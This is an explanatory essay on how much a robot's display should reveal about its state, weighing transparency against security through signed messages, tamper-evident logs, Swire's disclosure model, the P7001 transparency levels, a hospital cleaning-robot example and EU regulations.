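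Signed messages protect information on its way to the display. The robot uses a secret key to add a code to each message, and the tablet checks that the code matches. A thief on the network could not change "Room 3" to "Room 1" without the tablet detecting it. The thief could still resend an old message, so each message also needs a time or a serial number. But an intruder who controls the robot's computer can sign false messages with the real key, and the tablet will accept them.

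Code signing addresses an earlier stage of the attack, because the robot refuses to install software that its maker hasn't approved. Neupane and colleagues blame the lack of this check for the remote hacking of a Jeep Cherokee in 2015. Attackers could reprogram a chip in the head unit, the computer behind the dashboard's central screen, and send instructions to the steering and brakes. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Code signing would have blocked the reprogramming, but it doesn't remove flaws from software that the maker has approved.

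Tamper-evident logs help people find out afterwards what happened. One method gives each entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

fingerprintₙ = H(entryₙ, fingerprintₙ₋₁)

It is impractical to find two inputs for which the function H gives the same result, so changing entry 40 changes its fingerprint and every later one. The robot must send copies of the fingerprints to a separate computer, or an intruder could recalculate them all. If it sends one every minute, an intruder who breaks in at 14:00 can't secretly rewrite anything from before 13:59. The intruder can still add false entries after breaking in, so the log protects the record of how the attack began better than the record of what followed.

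A display could also show a warning such as "Data not verified" when its information can't be confirmed. The tablet would have to generate this warning, because an attacker who had compromised the robot could suppress one that the robot generated. It could appear whenever a signature was invalid, an update was late or the door reader's data contradicted the robot's. This wouldn't catch false data with a valid signature if no other source contradicted it. An attacker could also block updates until staff grew used to the warning and ignored it.

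People may disagree about what such a warning means. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a red crosswalk that a car projected onto the road to make pedestrians more vigilant. Half of the participants saw it as reinforcing a call for caution, but the other half found it contradictory, because a crosswalk means that pedestrians can cross and red means stop.

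## How should designers decide what to show, and to whom?

Signatures and separate sensors help people judge whether a display is true, but designers still have to decide what it should show. Security engineers have long argued about how far that decision should rely on secrecy.

### What plays the part of the key?

In the 19th century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a small secret that its users can change. A cipher that moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet fails this test, because the key is that number and an enemy who knows the method needs to try only 25 possibilities. Modern ciphers pass because no computer could try all their possible keys. RSA, a widely used cipher, has a completely public design. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden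 and Open in Computer Security*, notes that cryptographers see RSA's survival through years of open attack as a crucial sign that it is secure.

If a robot's password or message-signing key leaks, the manufacturer can replace it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) requires that any secret protecting a machine-learning system be efficiently replaceable after a leak, and that an attacker who queries the system be unable to learn anything about the secret. Suppose a robot's vision model overlooks people in a particular striped jacket. That weakness meets neither condition. To fix it, the manufacturer would have to collect new images, retrain and test the model, and update every robot. Meanwhile, anyone could discover it by wearing different clothes in front of a robot.

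Nothing in the vision model therefore serves as the key. A random choice can, if the robot makes a new one each time. Suppose a security robot picks its patrol order at random every night. A burglar who has read the published method still won't know tonight's order, which is the key, unless a screen in the lobby displays it.

Hiding the values an attacker would use to exploit a weakness doesn't remove the weakness. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) discusses defences that make a model's gradients useless to an attacker. Against these defences, adversarial examples made using a different model fooled the defended model more often than examples made using the defended model itself.

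*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) argues that some secrecy is acceptable because Kerckhoffs only warned against relying solely on the attacker's ignorance. It proposes keeping one classifier hidden to detect attackers who have learned to fool another. For example, a delivery robot could recognise pedestrians with its camera and check the result against a heat sensor without displaying the heat reading. A cardboard figure might fool the camera but not the heat sensor, and the mismatch would alert the operator. If the robot's screen showed the heat reading, the attacker would know to fake body heat too.

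*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity" And What They Mean for Transparent AI* (2025) similarly argues that obscurity is risky as the main protection but acceptable as one measure among many. It doesn't call for developers to disclose every detail of a system.

### When disclosure helps the defender

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) asks how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The answers give four cases, shown here with robot examples that are not Swire's.

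| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source: publishing how the robot encrypts its messages | Public domain: stating in the manual that the robot stops for people |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: telling hospitals that a compartment lock has a flaw | Military: posting tonight's patrol route |

Publishing the encryption method lets outside experts find mistakes in it. The flaw in the lock is harder to handle because hospitals need to know about it but a thief could use it, so the manufacturer would want to tell the hospitals first.

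According to Swire's 2001 draft, how long a secret lasts depends on whether attackers can try repeatedly, whether they learn from each attempt, and whether they tell each other what they learn. In his example, a pit covered with leaves may catch the first trespasser, but later ones will walk round it if they hear about it. A hidden camera stays useful for longer because a trespasser can walk past it without learning that it is there.

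Swire also imagines a program with 12 possible ways in, 11 of which destroy the attacker's copy. An attacker with a single copy has a 1 in 12 chance of success, while one with plenty of copies is certain to get in by the twelfth attempt, and after 6.5 attempts on average.

A visitor who tests a hospital robot in a corridor has few attempts before staff notice, but someone who has bought the same model can test it many times. Secrets about one place, such as a robot's timetable, can therefore last longer than secrets about a weakness that every copy shares. Designers gain more by restricting access to the timetable than by hoping that nobody will discover a shared weakness such as the striped jacket.

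Swire rates each factor in the model only as high or low. In *Swire on Disclosure*, Shostack objected that it is hard to estimate how much attackers learn from an attack, and that defenders who guess too low will make bad decisions. Swire agreed that the estimate is often hard to make. A robot manufacturer could measure part of this learning before release by giving one group of testers a robot with its display and another group the same robot without the display, then comparing how many attempts each group needs to fool the robot.

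Some evidence on disclosure comes from software. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares flaws that their discoverers announced publicly (full disclosure) with flaws that they first reported privately. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of their targets. An LSE article, apparently about the same research, reports that the data came from 2.4 billion security alerts at 960 firms. The total number of attacks was about the same either way, but they started and ended sooner after full disclosure.

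These were software flaws, which companies can often patch. Private warnings may be more valuable for robots than for software if a manufacturer needs months to retrain a vision model, because attacks that start sooner might not end sooner.

### How much P7001 asks a robot to show

Winfield and colleagues remark that a lack of transparency is "often a first line of defence". This is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle as long as there is a second line of defence. Leaving the room number off a delivery robot's screen makes it harder for a thief to find the medicine, and a locked compartment stops a thief who learns the number from taking it.

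The P7001 draft sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of its five groups of stakeholders. The levels for users and accident investigators, in a shortened version for robots, are:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
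| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A dated log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's physical outputs |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | The same log in a standard format, with high-level decisions |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The levels for investigators build on each other, but those for users do not. A robot can explain its last action without answering hypothetical questions. The levels for each group are also independent of those for the others, so a robot could log the reasons for its decisions for investigators while giving its users only a manual.

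Under the draft, a robot complies if it reaches level 1 for at least one group, so a manual alone could be enough. Winfield and colleagues recommend using an ethical risk assessment to choose the right levels. They also want transparency statements tied closely to established security standards such as ISO 27001 and NIST 800-53. Those standards include checks that protections are in place, for instance that a system encrypts patient records and shows them only to a defined list of people. Consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, a manufacturer can disclose how it protects the records without disclosing the records themselves.

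In *RoboTed*, Winfield and Winkle (2020) carried out such an assessment for an imaginary teddy bear with cameras, a chatbot and an internet connection. They followed BS 8611, a British standard that lists 20 ethical hazards. For each hazard, they identified the harm, rated the risk as high, medium or low, and proposed a remedy.

Winfield and Winkle rated weak security as a high risk because hackers could take over the robot bear's sensors and controls. They also rated the lack of data logs as a high risk because, if the bear harmed a child, nobody could find out why without them. They dropped a function that would have let parents watch and listen through the bear, because they thought parents might come to rely on it too much. Removing it would also take away a live view that a hacker could have misused.

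Winfield and Winkle acknowledge that the process is subjective and depends on the team's imagination. They recommend involving a wide range of potential users. For a state display, it would also make sense to involve a penetration tester.

### Recording much and displaying little

An ethical black box, the robot equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, lets designers keep detailed information about a robot's state without displaying it. *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2018) argues that people trust airliners partly because investigators examine accidents thoroughly and publicly. Passengers benefit from the flight recorder even though they don't see its data.

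In the teddy bear, the black box would be a secure logger that stores data only on the robot and keeps only the most recent few hours. If it kept six hours, someone who stole the bear and broke into the logger would get six hours of family life instead of several years. But if a parent discovered an injury the next morning, the robot would already have overwritten the evidence. The logger could lock the recording after a fall, a collision or an emergency stop, but something the bear said could frighten a child without triggering any of these.

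Someone who misused the robot could also wait for it to overwrite the record. Copying the log's fingerprints to another computer, as described earlier, would show whether anyone had altered an entry, but it would not restore overwritten entries.

A detailed recorder also adds to the attack surface. According to Winfield and colleagues, logging the reasons for decisions requires access to internal processes that a robot's normal software interface doesn't expose. The manufacturer has to build a new connection to those processes. If the connection can only send data to the recorder, an intruder can't use it to control the robot. If investigators read the recorder through a socket inside the locked casing, an intruder can't reach it over Wi-Fi either.

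### What each restriction costs

Adding noise to explanations, choosing routes that hide a robot's destination and signing messages can help, but most decisions about a display involve simpler restrictions on what it shows and to whom.

**Access by role** gives each group its own view. Nurses might see when a robot will arrive, while technicians see its fault codes. This keeps details from most people, but it can delay a repair if the only technician with access is off duty. It also doesn't stop a thief whose job gives them access.

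Authentication checks who is looking, which makes access by role possible but takes time. If 12 nurses each check the robot 10 times per shift and every login takes 15 seconds, logins use 30 minutes of staff time per shift. A badge reader that takes 2 seconds would reduce this to 4 minutes. When logins are slow, staff are tempted to share a password or leave the tablet unlocked, and then anyone can read the display. The emergency stop should never need a login.

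**Showing less detail** makes the display less useful to an attacker testing ways to fool the robot. Suppose a screen shows "sure" for confidence scores of 0.80 or more and "unsure" for lower scores. The attacker with the cardboard figure could no longer see the score fall from 0.92 to 0.86, but a technician would also miss the early signs of a dirty lens. The protection is weakest once an attacker gets the score down to about 0.80, because a tiny alteration can then change the word on the screen.

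**Summaries** replace a long reasoning trace with a sentence or two. They are easier to read, but the software that writes them may include a private detail or leave out a detail that would have revealed a fault. A fixed list of messages is safer. A robot that can show only eight messages, such as "Cleaning" or "Waiting for lift", reveals at most 3 bits of information at a time. It can't display private details such as a family's flight, but it also can't explain anything its designers didn't foresee.

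**Delay** protects information that soon goes out of date. A map that runs ten minutes late is little use to a thief who wants to intercept the robot, but also little use to a supervisor looking for a stuck robot. Delay fails when the robot has a routine, because yesterday's map shows where it will be at the same time today. Shostack + Friends (2013) suggest that an organisation publishing the attacks it has detected should wait until after the clean-up and keep a random 20% to 50% of them secret, so that attackers can't be sure which ones it noticed.

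**Query limits** slow down anyone who learns about a robot by asking it questions. If a robot answers 20 "why" questions a day per account, an attacker who needs 1,001 answers needs 51 days with one account, or six days with ten. The limit can also frustrate an owner trying to understand a fault. It doesn't protect a continuously updating screen, which an attacker can read without asking anything.

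**Local storage** keeps data on the robot, where a faulty permission check in the cloud, such as DJI's, can't expose it. But the manufacturer has a harder time spotting faults that affect many robots, and the owner may lose the data if the robot breaks. Someone who steals the robot may also get all the data on it, unless the robot encrypts its storage.

**Audit logs** record who looked at what. They can reveal that a technician's account opened the floor map 40 times in one night, but they don't stop anyone from looking. Like Swire's hidden camera, they can work without the attacker learning much from them. They fail if staff share accounts or nobody reads the logs. They also monitor honest staff, who may object.

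### A cleaning robot in a hospital

Winfield and colleagues described a fictional company, nextVac, that makes robot vacuum cleaners for homes and wants to sell a version to hospitals. Before anyone designed the hospital version, they set out the transparency it would need.

Users would get a manual and an interactive online guide (levels 1 and 2). The robot would use lights and sounds to show the public what it was doing, and its body would show where its sensors were. Accident investigators would get a log of high-level decisions (level 3), with no personal data. The company would not answer "why" or "what if" questions, because the robot has only a few behaviours and its lights and sounds already indicate them. It would not log the reasons for the robot's decisions either, partly because the robot doesn't learn.

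The table below develops this example. The first two items and the decision log come from the specification, and the rest are invented.

| Displayed item | Viewer | Benefit | Possible attack | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights and sounds for moving, turning and stopping | Everyone nearby | Avoiding collisions | Blocking the robot as it turns | Show |
| Marks on the body where the sensors are | Everyone nearby | Knowing what the robot can detect | Covering a sensor | Show |
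| "Needs help" light | Everyone nearby | Getting the robot moving again | Finding a robot that can't move away | Show, without the cause |
| Time of the next clean | Ward staff | Planning care around it | Predicting where the robot will be | Restrict to that ward |
| Map with the type of clean in each room | Cleaning supervisors | Checking that no room was missed | Inferring which patients have an infection | Restrict |
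| Fault codes | Technicians | Faster repairs | Learning which parts fail | Restrict |
| Log of decisions | Accident investigators | Explaining an accident | Reconstructing staff routines | Store on the robot |
| Labels and confidence scores for objects | Ward staff | Spotting vision errors | Testing what the robot fails to see | Drop |

The turn signal should be visible to everyone, without a login. A patient with a walking frame may need several seconds to get out of the way, and the signal gives them that time. Anyone who wants to block the robot can do so without the signal.

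Designers should restrict access to the map because it reveals information about patients as well as the robot. Suppose 3 of the 20 rooms on a ward need disinfecting after an infection. Without the map, a visitor who knows that a neighbour is in Room 12 would see a 15% chance that the room is one of the three. If the map marks Room 12 for disinfection, the visitor can be almost certain. Supervisors still need the map to check the work, so they would open it with a badge, and an audit log would record each viewing. Nurses would see only the time of the next clean.

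This doesn't hide everything. If disinfecting a room takes 40 minutes and an ordinary clean takes 15, someone in the corridor can tell them apart by timing them. But that person has to stay there and learns about one room at a time, whereas an intruder with access to the map could collect a month of records for the whole hospital.

The confidence scores should not appear on the ward. A nurse can't do much with the fact that the robot is 86% sure it has seen a chair, but a visitor trying to fool the robot could watch the score to see what works. Since the robot doesn't learn, any weakness the visitor finds will remain until the manufacturer changes the software. Engineers can still see the scores when they test the robot at the factory. The drawback is that a technician on the ward can't immediately see why the robot hesitates in front of a glass door, and may have to reproduce the problem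 elsewhere.

Winfield and colleagues see value in writing down why a robot does not need a higher level. A written reason makes it easier to notice when that reason no longer applies. If nextVac later gave the robot a model that kept learning on the wards, the argument for not logging the robot's reasons would fail, and the company would have to repeat the assessment.

### What EU law requires

Three EU laws require manufacturers both to inform people and to keep attackers out. The laws mostly avoid a conflict between these duties by specifying who should receive the information.

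Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough that the organisations deploying them can interpret their output and use them properly. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Under a 2026 amendment, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 13 doesn't require a display that bystanders can see, so a hospital could receive the explanations through a manual and a restricted dashboard.

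The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that connect to a network, but exempts some that have their own rules, such as medical devices. It requires manufacturers to control access, collect only the data they need and limit the attack surface. They must also publish information about flaws they have fixed, but in justified cases can wait until users have had a chance to install the update. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

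The Machinery Regulation, which as adopted applies from 20 January 2027, comes closest to requiring a state display. Machines that change their own behaviour and work with some autonomy must communicate their planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, such as what they will do and why. The nextVac robot doesn't learn, so it may fall outside this rule. The same machines must keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, far longer than the few hours proposed for the teddy bear. To comply without keeping a year of video, a manufacturer could store the decision data separately from the images.

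### What people want from a robot at home

Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025), in *Is it always watching?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States about a home robot that could see, listen, move around and learn about its owner. The researchers based the robot on five commercial models, including Eilik, one of the companion robots that Azdoufal later examined.

Almost all the participants expected trustworthy information about the robot's security and its use of data. About half wanted to know what data the robot would collect and infer, and about half wanted to know how the company would protect it. Some asked for a light or sound to show when the robot was collecting data, and some wanted to control who could use the robot or see its data. One didn't want house guests to have easy access to it. A few wanted to review and delete recordings, or to cover the sensors.

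Much of this information would be of little use to an attacker. A company can explain what data it collects and how long it keeps that data without showing anyone the recordings. The interviews are weaker evidence about displays of a robot's plans or confidence, because the questions focused on privacy and security. Most participants had also never encountered a social robot, and some found it hard to imagine what could go wrong.

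The recording light lets guests see when the camera is on, but it also lets a burglar see when it is off. Hiding the light would make the camera more like Swire's hidden one and might help to catch the burglar, but it would also mean recording guests without their knowledge every day for the sake of a burglary that may never happen. For most homes, it is better to show the light to everyone and restrict the recordings to the owner. The manufacturer should also wire the light to the camera's power supply, so that an intruder who controls the robot's software can't turn on the camera without the light.
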